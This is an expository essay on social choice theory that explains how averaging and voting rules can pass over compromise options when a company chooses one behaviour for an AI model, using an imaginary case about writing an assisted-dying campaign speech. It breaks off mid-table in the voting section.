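# Why voting and averaging can miss compromise options, and what this shows about choosing shared AI behaviour

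## Two opposed groups and an option that neither ranks first

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn the conflicting preferences of several people into one decision. Voting is one such rule. Another is to add up how much each person values each option and choose the option with the largest total, which Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, call the most commonly accepted way of finding a compromise. When two groups want opposite things, either rule can reject a compromise option, meaning one that neither group ranks first but that each finds much better than the other group's favourite.

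The problem arises in AI because one system often serves people who disagree about how it should behave. Developers commonly train a language model on human judgements. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit one scoring function to all the comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure treats conflict between annotators as noise around one correct answer. Where the annotators really do disagree, the scoring function amounts to a collective decision that the developers have made without stating the rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that the task is to choose a principled way of combining views, since there is no single true preference to discover.

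### A contested request

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose assistant to write a speech urging voters to legalise assisted dying. Group 1, which makes up 60% of the people with a stake, thinks an assistant should write any lawful persuasive text an adult requests. Group 2, the other 40%, thinks a machine that everyone uses should not campaign on questions of life and death. The company behind the assistant has to choose one behaviour for requests like this. Giving each user a preferred version would not satisfy group 2, because its members object to what the assistant writes for other people.

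| Option | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: write the speech as asked | 100 | 0 |
| B: decline | 0 | 100 |
| C: write the speech and attach the main arguments against it | x | x |

The case and its numbers are imaginary. Each group gives the compromise option, C, a score x between 0 and 100. At x = 80, each group thinks C is nearly as good as its own favourite and far better than the other group's. At x = 20, C is a confused mix that neither group likes.

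A stakeholder is anyone whom the decision affects in a way that matters morally. Here, that includes the user who asked for the speech and the voters who might hear it. The numbers in the table stand for choiceworthiness, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Below, it is a number for how strongly a group or a moral theory favours an option. A weight is a group's or theory's share of influence, and the weights here are 0.6 and 0.4.

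Averaging means choosing the option with the highest weighted sum of choiceworthiness. If v₁ and v₂ are the two groups' numbers for an option, its score is 0.6 × v₁ + 0.4 × v₂. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. Majority voting means any rule that lets a bloc of more than half the voters secure its first choice. A lottery is a random choice between options with stated probabilities, such as a coin toss between A and B.

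A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from A to C is not one, because group 2 gains x but group 1 loses 100 − x. Moving from B to C is not one either, because the gains and losses are the same with the groups swapped. Since the groups don't both prefer C to what the larger group wants, any argument for C has to justify a loss to one of them.

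The table also assumes that both columns use the same scale, which the groups' own views do not establish. A group's opinions may fix the order of the options and the relative size of the gaps between them, but not the unit. MacAskill and colleagues note that if one set of numbers represents a view of this kind, so does any set produced by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. The figures 0, 200 and 2x would therefore describe group 2 as accurately as 0, 100 and x, but they would double its influence on the weighted sum.

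No obvious fact settles which unit is right, either. MacAskill and colleagues consider killing one person to save fifty. A theory of rights forbids it, utilitarianism (the theory that one should bring about the most wellbeing) requires it, and the two theories don't establish which has more at stake. Some theories may provide even less information. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that on Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying, but it makes no sense to compare the size of that gap with another. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes one remedy, which is to rescale every theory's numbers to the same range so that each theory has equal influence. The table follows that convention, which is a decision about fairness rather than a measurement. If group 2 saw a grave wrong where group 1 saw a minor inconvenience, the equal ranges would hide the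 difference.

### Where the two rules come from

Both rules entered the debate about AI through philosophers' work on what one person should do when unsure which moral theory is true.

Averaging is based on expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty about facts. Under this theory, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results for each act, and picks the act with the highest total. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes how the same method applies to morality, with credence (a person's degree of belief in a moral theory) replacing probability and choiceworthiness replacing utility.

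MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows the facts but not how much she owes to distant strangers. With invented numbers for her doubt, she might have a credence of 0.3 in a demanding theory, on which the meal is 50 points worse than the nets, and 0.7 in a relaxed one, on which the nets are 5 points worse than the meal. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 50 = 15 points for the meal and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points for the nets. Averaging favours the nets, although Alice thinks the theory that recommends them is probably false. This sensitivity to stakes is a large part of averaging's appeal. MacAskill and colleagues defend averaging as the default way to act under moral uncertainty, provided that the theories yield comparable numbers.

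The moral parliament began with doubts about that proviso. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asked what to do about an act that adds 5 units to total happiness but takes 2 from average happiness, when one is unsure which of the two matters. Working with the philosopher Toby Ord, he suggested imagining that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support across issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly but might give part of their income to research on threats to human survival, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away everything else for that funding.

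Bostrom added that the delegates should believe an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so that even a large bloc can gain from bargaining. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord gave the parliament its first formal treatment, and they date the first suggestion of it to 2006. They call the procedure that the delegates believe in "proportional chances voting".

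Newberry and Ord try their parliament on Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 also care about the welfare of vertebrates, 10 care about the welfare of all animals, and 20 hold that eating pork is always forbidden. The curry is the sole first choice of only the 10 who care about all animals, but no delegate strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord think it is the most plausible outcome of the bargaining and that averaging would probably favour it too. The example assigns no numbers, so this is a judgement rather than a derivation, but it shows that neither rule was meant to work against options in the middle.

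### From one person's doubt to a society's disagreement

Applying this to AI means replacing moral theories with people. MacAskill and colleagues had already done the reverse when they adapted social choice theory, replacing individuals with moral theories and preferences with choiceworthiness. The same mathematics works in both cases, and averaging across people is a weighted form of utilitarianism.

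Work on averaging includes *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), which reports two reasons Bogosian gave in 2017 for building moral uncertainty into machines: moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and where opinion is widely spread, any single theory is unlikely to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by Ecoffet and Lehman, applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Work on voting includes Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which discusses an automated moral parliament. A computer simulates stakeholders with different values, who deliberate, negotiate and vote, and the AI follows the result. Dale and Saad also argue for a parliamentary approach in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

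This step changes the weights from credences, which are degrees of belief, to population shares, which are head counts. If Alice has a credence of 0.6 in a theory, she thinks it more likely true than not, and a good argument should change her credence. But when 60% of stakeholders belong to group 1, every member of both groups may be certain, and a good argument changes the share only if it changes people's minds. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) makes the related point that work on moral uncertainty deals with views competing within one agent and does not directly address how to respond to other people's confidence in a public dispute.

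This weakens the usual defence of averaging. When Alice buys the nets, she takes a risk by her own lights, since the possible loss and gain are both part of her estimate of what she ought to do. With the assistant, a gain for group 1 does not compensate group 2 for its loss. One can still hold that only the total matters, and MacAskill and colleagues note that many social choice theorists are drawn to weighted utilitarianism when the numbers needed for it are available. But that is a moral position about how to treat people, which group 2 may reject, and the analogy with probability does not establish it.

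The parliament also changes when its delegates represent real groups. When one person uses it to weigh their own moral views, the delegates are imaginary, so Bostrom can stipulate that they never learn how the votes really count. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the deception. A simulated assembly could hide the rule from its simulated members, but the real stakeholders would know it, and group 1 would have reason to ask why its delegates had bargained under a false belief. Real groups can also overstate how much they care, which a person consulting their own conscience has no reason to do.

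In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that a person who consults an inner parliament still has to justify the outcome to others whose credences are different and equally reasonable. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not count on persuading everyone else, and building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different values could all regard as fair.

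One could resist this line of thought by treating the disagreement itself as evidence. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, uses everyday cases to distinguish disagreements about facts from conflicts between preferences. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact, and once the fact is known nobody owes the mistaken party a concession. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to find, and they need a fair compromise. A moral dispute could be of either kind. Someone who believes in moral truth might treat the 60% share as a credence in the majority's view, but would need a further premise about how well majorities track moral truth. Robinson doubts that the wisdom of crowds applies to morality, since a popular vote on physics would produce folk physics. Schuster and Kilov,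 in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), argue that on morally controversial questions, current training methods offer neither enough evidence that an answer is right nor the political legitimacy to impose it.

### What would make the third option attractive

In *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, the philosopher Harry Lloyd (2024) treats moral parliaments and averaging across society as rival proposals for what an AI should follow. He argues that both fail to select attractive compromise options when they are available, and he proposes a rule modelled on bargaining instead. His criticism of parliaments is the more surprising, because Newberry and Ord recommend theirs for its ability to find compromises. Whether the criticism applies to their version depends on what the delegates may do before they vote and how their votes determine the outcome.

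We need a test for "attractive" that does not assume the answer. Newberry and Ord call a compromise good when all parties are almost as happy as if they had got their own way entirely. In the table, that means x is close to 100, but the definition sets no threshold.

Comparing C with lotteries between A and B gives a sharper threshold. Let x = 80 mean that a group is indifferent between getting C for certain and taking an 80% chance of its own favourite with a 20% chance of the other group's. A fair coin toss between A and B is worth 50 to each group. If x is above 50, both groups prefer C to the toss, so C is a Pareto improvement, judged before the coin lands. If x is below 50, both prefer the toss, and there is little reason to choose C. A lottery whose chances match the population shares is worth 60 to group 1 and 40 to group 2, so both prefer C to it once x exceeds 60. These comparisons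 hold even if the two groups' numbers are not on a common scale, because each group's numbers are compared only with each other.

Group 1 may still object that it never agreed to toss a coin and that, because it has 60% of the population behind it, C should be compared with getting A outright. Anyone who still finds C attractive must think that a majority of this size is not entitled to everything it wants when a small concession would spare the minority a large loss.

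An option can have a high value on paper without being accepted, and only evidence about people can show whether they would accept it. A philosopher who enters a high x in a table is guessing what members of both groups would say when they saw the speech with its attached objections. Robinson cites the worry that citizens who reject the ethical principles in self-driving cars will refuse to use the cars, and adds that no method of compromise can guarantee that everyone accepts the result.

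Some middle options also deserve to lose. Halpern and colleagues mention a classic complaint that rules rewarding broad acceptability favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. If the dispute over the speech is more like the one about the cinema than the one about the holiday, in that one group is right, then C's position between the two groups does not count in its favour.

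## How averaging passes over a compromise

Let w be group 1's weight and 1 − w be group 2's. In the assisted-dying case, writing the speech as asked (A) scores 100w and declining (B) scores 100(1 − w). Writing the speech with the objections attached (C) scores x whatever the weights are, because both groups give it x. Averaging selects C when x is greater than both 100w and 100(1 − w), which means that w lies between 1 − x/100 and x/100.

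| x | Group 1 weights at which C wins | Scores of A, B and C at 60/40 | Winner at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 60, 40, 70 | C |
| 55 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 60, 40, 55 | A |
| 45 | none | 60, 40, 45 | A |

At x = 45, C cannot have the highest score, because w would have to be both above 0.55 and below 0.45. C scores 45, while the better of A and B always scores at least 50.

If C replaces A, group 1 loses 100 − x points and group 2 gains x. With a 60/40 split, a point lost by group 1 counts 1.5 times as much as a point gained by group 2, so averaging favours C only if group 2 gains more than 1.5 points for each point group 1 loses. At x = 70, group 2 gains 70 points while group 1 loses 30, a ratio of about 2.3 to one, so C has the higher average. At x = 55, the ratio is 55 to 45, or about 1.2 to one, so A does. The threshold rises with the size of the majority. If group 1 made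 up 90% of the population, x would have to exceed 90.

At 60/40, averaging selects C when x is above 60, which is also when both groups prefer C to a lottery that matches the population shares. The two thresholds coincide at every weight, because such a lottery is worth 100w to group 1 and 100(1 − w) to group 2. The disputed cases at 60/40 are therefore those with x between 50 and 60, where both groups prefer C to a fair coin toss but averaging still selects A.

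Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the figures in the first row, divided by 100. The bargaining rule they examine selects the middle option at the same weights as averaging does, from 0.3 to 0.7, so the two rules agree on a compromise of this kind.

Suppose the company redesigned C by keeping the speech intact and moving the objections to a short note at the end. If group 1 valued this version at 75 and group 2 at 45, its score would be 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 45 = 63, which is higher than A's. Averaging can thus pass over an even-handed compromise but select one that leans towards the larger group.

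### Straight indifference lines

The pattern has a geometrical explanation. If we plot each option as a point, with group 1's number on the horizontal axis and group 2's on the vertical axis, A is at the bottom right, B is at the top left, and C is on the diagonal between them. All the points with the same weighted sum form a straight line, called an indifference line because the rule treats them as equally good. With 60/40 weights, the line drops 1.5 units for every unit to the right.

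The option with the highest weighted sum is the first one that such a line touches as it slides from the far top right towards the bottom left without turning. Changing the weights tilts the line, but it stays straight, so the first option it touches is always on the outer edge of the set, where a rubber band stretched around all the points would touch them. With x = 70, C sticks out beyond the straight segment from A to B, so some lines reach it first. If x is 45 instead, C is behind that segment, and every line reaches A or B before C.

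Newberry and Ord draw this picture for two moral theories, each of which rates its own favourite option highly and the other's as barely conscionable. They shade the region of options that are at least somewhat choiceworthy under both theories, and suggest that any of these would be more appropriate than either extreme. Averaging cannot select an option in that region if it lies below the line joining the extremes, whatever credences and scales are used. They add that averaging selects options on or above the line only for a narrow range of credences and scales.

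Newberry and Ord's claim about the options below the line is exact. Rescaling a theory's numbers stretches the picture in one direction, which keeps straight lines straight and leaves C on the same side of the segment. Whether their claim about the narrow range holds depends on how far above the line the option is. C wins over a range of weights 2x/100 − 1 wide, which is 0.1 at x = 55, 0.4 at x = 70 and 0.8 at x = 90. A good compromise in their sense, one that leaves everyone almost fully satisfied, wins at nearly all weights, so averaging mostly passes over compromises that are only fairly good.

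In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, averaging selects an excellent compromise. Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to local homeless people. On a utilitarian theory, reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless, and killing one is slightly better than letting two die. On a common-sense theory, refusing to kill is much better than killing, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. If she refuses to kill and funds the work on extinction, the result scores 9 on both theories, on scales from −10 to 10. That is x = 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, so averaging selects this combination whenever the utilitarian theory's weight is between 0.05 and 0.95. Averaging gives the same answer if she takes the two decisions separately,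 because each theory's large stake outweighs the other's small one, so each theory prevails on its most important issue without any negotiation.

Engineers know the geometry from design problems with competing goals, such as making an aircraft part both light and cheap. The Pareto front is the set of designs on which one goal can improve only if another gets worse. A common method is to add the goals up with weights and have a computer find the best total. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why this method finds points on all parts of the front only when the front is convex. They treated the goals as quantities to minimise, so in a diagram of benefits like the one above, a convex front bulges outwards.

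*ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a conversational tool for such problems, uses the standard term "unsupported" for points on the front that no weighted sum selects. C at x = 45 is unsupported because no weights pick it, even though neither A nor B is better than C for both groups.

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested the weighted sum with 99 weights on 10,001 points along a front that sags inwards, and it selected only the endpoints. The most balanced point on the curve scored about 0.56 on both criteria, where 0 is ideal and 1 is worst. That equals a benefit of about 44 out of 100 on each, almost the same as C at x = 45.

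Three other formulas in Frommann's comparison did reach the interior. One of them mainly minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. In the running example at x = 45, that shortfall is 0.6 × 55 = 33 for C, 40 for A and 60 for B, so this formula would choose C. But it would also choose C at x = 35, where C's shortfall is 39 against 40 for A, although each group values a fair coin toss at 50. Reaching points behind the line helps an engineer who wants to see every possible design before deciding, but those points aren't necessarily good choices.

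The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns against using weighted sums when nobody knows the shape of the Pareto front in advance, because weighted sums tend to favour extreme solutions. The warning applies to the company with the assistant, because the company is unlikely to know how each group would rate every way of answering the request.

### Dividing a budget

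The shape of the front often depends on how quickly each side's satisfaction grows as it gets more of what it wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss James, a donor who can split a fixed sum between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare, and who is unsure how to weigh the two. Suppose instead that two groups, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, share such a budget, that each cares only about its own cause, and that a fraction s goes to group 1's cause.

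Suppose first that value rises in proportion to money, so that group 1's number is 100s and group 2's is 100(1 − s). The weighted sum is then 60s + 40(1 − s), or 40 + 20s. It is highest at s = 1, where group 1's cause gets everything. The result would be the same with weights of 51/49. All divisions tie only when the weights are exactly equal. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, proved that such ties are always exceptional. With two objectives, the ratios of weights at which a weighted sum can have winners with different values form at most a countable set (one that could be written out as a list). A small change in the weights can therefore move the winner from one extreme to the other, skipping the divisions in between.

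Next suppose that each cause has diminishing returns, with values of 100√s and 100√(1 − s). The first quarter of the budget now brings a cause half of its possible value. Averaging shifts money until a little more would do the same weighted good on either side:

0.6/√s = 0.4/√(1 − s)

Squaring both sides gives s = 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 9/13, or about 69%. Group 1's number is then about 83 and group 2's about 55. The weighted sum is about 72, compared with 60 if group 1's cause took the whole budget. So when the front bulges outwards, averaging can pick a compromise that serves both groups well.

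But it does not give group 1 a share equal to its weight. With a weight of 0.6, group 1 gets 69% of the money. With 0.7 it gets about 84%, and with 0.9 almost 99%. Das and Dennis found the same mismatch in design problems, where evenly spaced weights do not usually produce evenly spaced points, even on a convex front. People who agree to "60% of the influence" may not realise that this means 69% of the money.

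With increasing returns, the front curves inward. Suppose each cause were a campaign to change a law, which achieves little until it has nearly all the money it needs. If the first cause received a share s of the budget, the values might be 100s² and 100(1 − s)². An even split would give each group 25, while a coin toss for the whole budget would have an expected value of 50 for each. The even split is a poor compromise in this case, and averaging correctly passes over it.

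Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report anecdotally that many people in James's position feel a strong pull towards splitting the money, sometimes even when the values are arguably proportional to the sums. Averaging can justify a split, even or uneven, only if at least one side has diminishing returns. A bargaining rule can justify one without diminishing returns, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this is an advantage. If values really are proportional, 60% of the budget for certain is worth the same to group 1 as a 60% chance of the whole budget. They think most people who like splitting would be unhappy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum instead. That suggests either that the values are not proportional or that the pull towards splitting is mistaken. Another possibility is that people care about how the money is shared, apart from how much each side values its part.

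### Scales and stakes

All the results so far depend on the convention of putting both groups on a scale from 0 to 100, and a different convention can change the winner. Take the case of x = 55 at 60/40 and stretch only group 2's scale:

| Group 2's scale | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 60 | 40 | 55 | A |
| 0 to 150 | 60 | 60 | 66 | C |
| 0 to 200 | 60 | 80 | 77 | B |

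All three rows describe group 2's views equally well. Doubling group 2's scale has the same effect on the choice as raising its weight from 0.4 to about 0.57. A company that reports only the winning option has therefore decided both how many people are on each side and how much each side's satisfaction counts, and the effects of these two decisions cannot be separated in the calculation.

Giving everyone the same range is one way to make their scores comparable, but the range depends on which options are on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who awards grants and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. His first three applications are for cash transfers to poor communities, a leaflet campaign for veganism, and an attempt to eradicate a disease that mostly affects humans. They score 10, 20 and 15 on the all-species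 theory and 10, 0 and 9 on the humans-only theory. If he gives the theories equal credence and stretches both ranges to run from 0 to 100, the cash transfers and the leaflets average 50 and the disease project wins with 70.

A fourth application then arrives, for experiments injecting rats with random chemicals. The all-species theory gives it −50 and the humans-only theory gives it 0. Nobody would fund it. But it widens the all-species theory's range of scores, so that theory's gaps between the other three applications shrink when the scores are rescaled. The cash transfers now score about 93 and the disease project about 91, so adding a bad application has changed which good one wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scales using only options on the Pareto front, which would exclude the rat experiments. A new option on the front could still change the scales.

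One could instead leave each view's stakes unscaled, as Alice did when she chose the bed nets over the meal. But if stakes have no limit, a view with very little weight can determine the decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

In the running example, suppose group 2 made up only 1% of the population but its scale ran from 0 to 50,000, and suppose C is worth 70% of the maximum to each group. A would score 99, C about 419 and B 500. The assistant would decline, as 1% of people want, against the wishes of everyone else, and C would lose although both groups rate it highly. Heiyau, another character in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper, is almost sure that insects cannot suffer. She still devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, because there are about 10¹⁹ insects and that number is very large even when multiplied by her small credence that they can suffer.

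Averaging has a worse problem when the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie has a value of 9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Even 1% of minus infinity is minus infinity, so averaging forbids the lie. In practice, Doug would also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so not lying would score minus infinity too. More generally, he would have some credence in a theory on which any given option is infinitely wrong and some in a theory on which it is infinitely right, so its weighted sum would be undefined.

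MacAskill and colleagues defend averaging, but they do not accept Doug's result or tell him to have no credence in absolutism. Their main reply is that tiny chances of enormous outcomes cause the same problem for decisions under ordinary factual uncertainty, so whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. They also suggest that an absolutist theory might only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, in which case the calculation should use only its ranking.

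The reply about factual uncertainty is less useful for a decision among people. Expected utility theory does not require anyone to let 1% of the public override the rest, and a company could refuse to accept numbers of any size. Putting everyone's numbers on a common range prevents the 1% from overriding the rest, but it also hides real differences in how much people have at stake.

### Harsanyi's theorem

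The economist John Harsanyi gave a stronger argument for averaging than its sensitivity to stakes. His *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) derives the weighted sum from general conditions on rational choice. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken summing for granted, and they find Harsanyi's arguments for it compelling.

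Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions for the theorem, which concerns rankings of lotteries over outcomes for a fixed population:

- each individual's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory;
- the overall ranking, which states what is better all things considered, obeys them too;
- if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

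The last of these is called ex ante Pareto, because it compares people's prospects before the outcomes are known. If all three conditions hold, a sum of individual utilities, each suitably scaled, represents the overall ranking. These are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which measure how much someone values an option by the gambles they would accept in its place. The x in the running example is one such utility.

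The theorem can be applied to the two groups by treating each as a single individual. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries that are equally good for both groups are equally good overall, so a lottery's overall value depends only on its values for the two groups. The other conditions imply that mixing lotteries averages their values, both for each group and overall, in proportion to their probabilities. For example, a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries is worth exactly halfway between them. A rule that calculates the overall value from the two groups' values and preserves these averages must be a weighted sum, apart from a constant. The straight indifference lines that seemed like a defect of the method therefore follow from the conditions.

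Judging C better overall than both A and B at x = 45 leads to a contradiction. By expected utility theory, C must then be better than any lottery between A and B, since a lottery cannot be worth more than its best prize. But a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 50 to each group and C is worth only 45, so the toss is better than C by the Pareto condition. Any lottery that gives A a chance between 45% and 55% is better than C for both groups, in expectation. For every option below the line, some lottery between the extremes likewise gives both groups more in expectation.

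This is a serious answer to Newberry and Ord's diagram. They treat averaging's failure to reach the options below the line as a weakness, but the theorem gives a reason not to want those options. The answer is much weaker at x = 55, where no lottery between A and B is better than C for both groups. C loses there only because the weights are 60/40. It would win at 50/50, and those weights would satisfy Harsanyi's three conditions just as well. The conditions fix the form of the rule but not how much each group's satisfaction counts, so someone who thinks averaging wrongs group 2 at x = 55 can accept the whole theorem and still dispute the weights.

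The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown how to add up attitudes to gambles, which may differ from wellbeing. Greaves replies that "wellbeing" had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi could not have got it wrong and the dispute is largely about words. Attitudes to risk still create a practical difficulty. If the members of group 2 are more cautious than those of group 1, they will demand a higher chance of B before giving up a certain C, and so report a higher x, even if C satisfies them no better than it satisfies group 1.

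The conditions also assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's results hold for risk, where the chances are given, but do not extend to uncertainty, where people form their own probabilities. The effect of an AI-written speech on a referendum has no known probabilities, unlike a coin toss. Group 1 might accept C because it thinks the attached objections will change nobody's mind, and group 2 because it thinks they will change many. Both groups would then prefer C to A or to a toss, but their reasons cannot both be right. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people deserve deference about their tastes but not about their factual beliefs. If so, this sort of agreement is a weak basis for a Pareto condition.

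### A fair chance and a fair result

The economist Peter Diamond raised the best-known objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain it with a hospital that has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. The hospital could toss a coin or give the kidney to patient 1.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
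| Toss for it | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 2 gets the kidney |
| No toss | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 1 gets the kidney |

The outcome is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney, so the two policies lead to equally good outcomes however the coin lands. Expected utility theory then requires the hospital to be indifferent between the policies. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives patient 2 a "fair shake". If he is right, the overall ranking violates one of the theorem's conditions.

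Harsanyi defended the principle in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), calling it an absolutely compelling requirement of rationality for serious policy decisions. The philosopher John Broome was more conciliatory and proposed counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. Getting the kidney after a fair toss is then a different outcome from getting it through favouritism, and the conflict with expected utility theory disappears. Bradley and Stefánsson think there is some truth in this, but it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes. They instead let chances have value in themselves, so that a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more than half as much to a patient as getting one.

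The objection exposes a gap in the defence of averaging. The argument against C at x = 45 was that both groups would prefer a coin toss between A and B, but averaging does not give them that toss. At 60/40 the toss scores 50 and A scores 60, so averaging chooses A, and group 2 gets a certain 0 instead of the certain 45 it would get from C. Averaging never strictly prefers a lottery to the better of its prizes, because the lottery's weighted sum always lies between those of the prizes.

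If Diamond is right, there is a case for actually holding the toss, which would give group 2 a real chance and which both groups prefer to C. Choosing C at x = 45 requires a different premise. The toss would leave one group with everything it wanted and the other with nothing, while C gives each group something. People who think such inequality is bad in itself may prefer C even though both groups would rather gamble, which means rejecting the ex ante Pareto condition. Greaves mentions equality as a principled reason for rejecting it. But choosing C then overrides a preference that everyone affected shares, which is hard to justify as a concession to any of them.

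How much the difference matters depends on how often the coin is tossed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that if many donors each toss a weighted coin to decide where their whole budget goes, the total will almost certainly be split roughly according to the coin's weights. Likewise, an assistant that tossed a fair coin for every request would write about half of the speeches and decline the rest. This is a sort of compromise, but users who got different answers to the same request might find it hard to accept. If the company instead tosses once and applies the result to everyone, the losing group has had a fair chance but has to live with the other group's favourite until the company reconsiders.

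## How voting passes over a compromise

With a 60/40 split, averaging selects the compromise once both groups value it at more than 60. Under plurality voting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls the most widely used method, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone names their favourite, writing the speech as asked (A) gets 60 votes out of 100, declining (B) gets 40, and writing it with the opposing arguments attached (C) gets none. C gets no votes even if both groups value it at 99 (x = 99), when choosing C over A would mean that group 1 lost one point and group 2 gained 99.

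### A bloc of more than half

A plurality ballot records only a voter's first choice. A full ranking adds the order of the other options, but still doesn't show how strongly the voter prefers one option to another. Group 1 ranks A, C, B and group 2 ranks B, C, A whether x is 99 or 1. If the company held a separate vote on each pair of options, A would beat both C and B by 60 to 40. This makes A the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in one-to-one votes, so a rule designed to find Condorcet winners also rejects C.

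Newberry and Ord describe plurality voting with a bloc this large as a dictatorship by the majority. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, proved that many other methods give a majority the same power. They call a method majoritarian if any group of more than half the voters can guarantee that an option of its choice wins, whatever everyone else does. Every method that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one is majoritarian. If all 60 members of group 1 put A first, A beats every other option one-to-one, however the other 40 vote.

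When there are only two options, a well-known argument supports majority rule. Suppose the company had ruled out B and was choosing between A and C. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions: it handles every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters switch to an option, so that even one switch breaks a tie. Any rule that made C win this vote would have to break at least one of these conditions.

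Equal treatment of voters is the condition that conflicts with averaging. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when some people have more at stake than others, weighting each vote by the voter's stake gives the highest total. A voter's stake is the difference the decision makes to them. Between A and C, each member of group 1 has a stake of 100 − x and each member of group 2 has a stake of x. C wins the weighted vote whenever x is above 60, as it does under averaging. At x = 99, it wins by 3,960 to 60. An ordinary majority vote between two options therefore gives the same result as averaging would if everyone had the same stake.

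The Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed, gives some credit for second places. With three options, each ballot gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the third. A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points, C gets 60 + 40 = 100, and B gets 40 × 2 = 80, so A still wins. Because the points are evenly spaced, a second choice counts for half as much as a first, and the result is the same as averaging would give at x = 50, whatever x really is. As long as everyone ranks C second, C scores 100 however voters split between the groups, and the larger group's favourite always scores more.

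Whether C wins under this method also depends on which other options the company lists. Suppose it adds C′, a slightly clumsier version of C that both groups rank just below it. With four options, each ballot gives three, two, one and zero points. A now has 180 points, B has 120, C has 200 and C′ has 100, so C wins although nobody has changed their mind. Adding a clumsier version of A instead would increase A's lead over C. MacAskill and colleagues, who favour the Borda count for moral theories that only rank options, acknowledge that it is sensitive to how one divides up the options. This gives considerable power to whoever drafts the company's list.

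### Too few first places

A middle option can lose even when no group has a majority. Suppose a quarter of the stakeholders think C is best because they want the assistant to help with political speeches but also to inform the people who hear them.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
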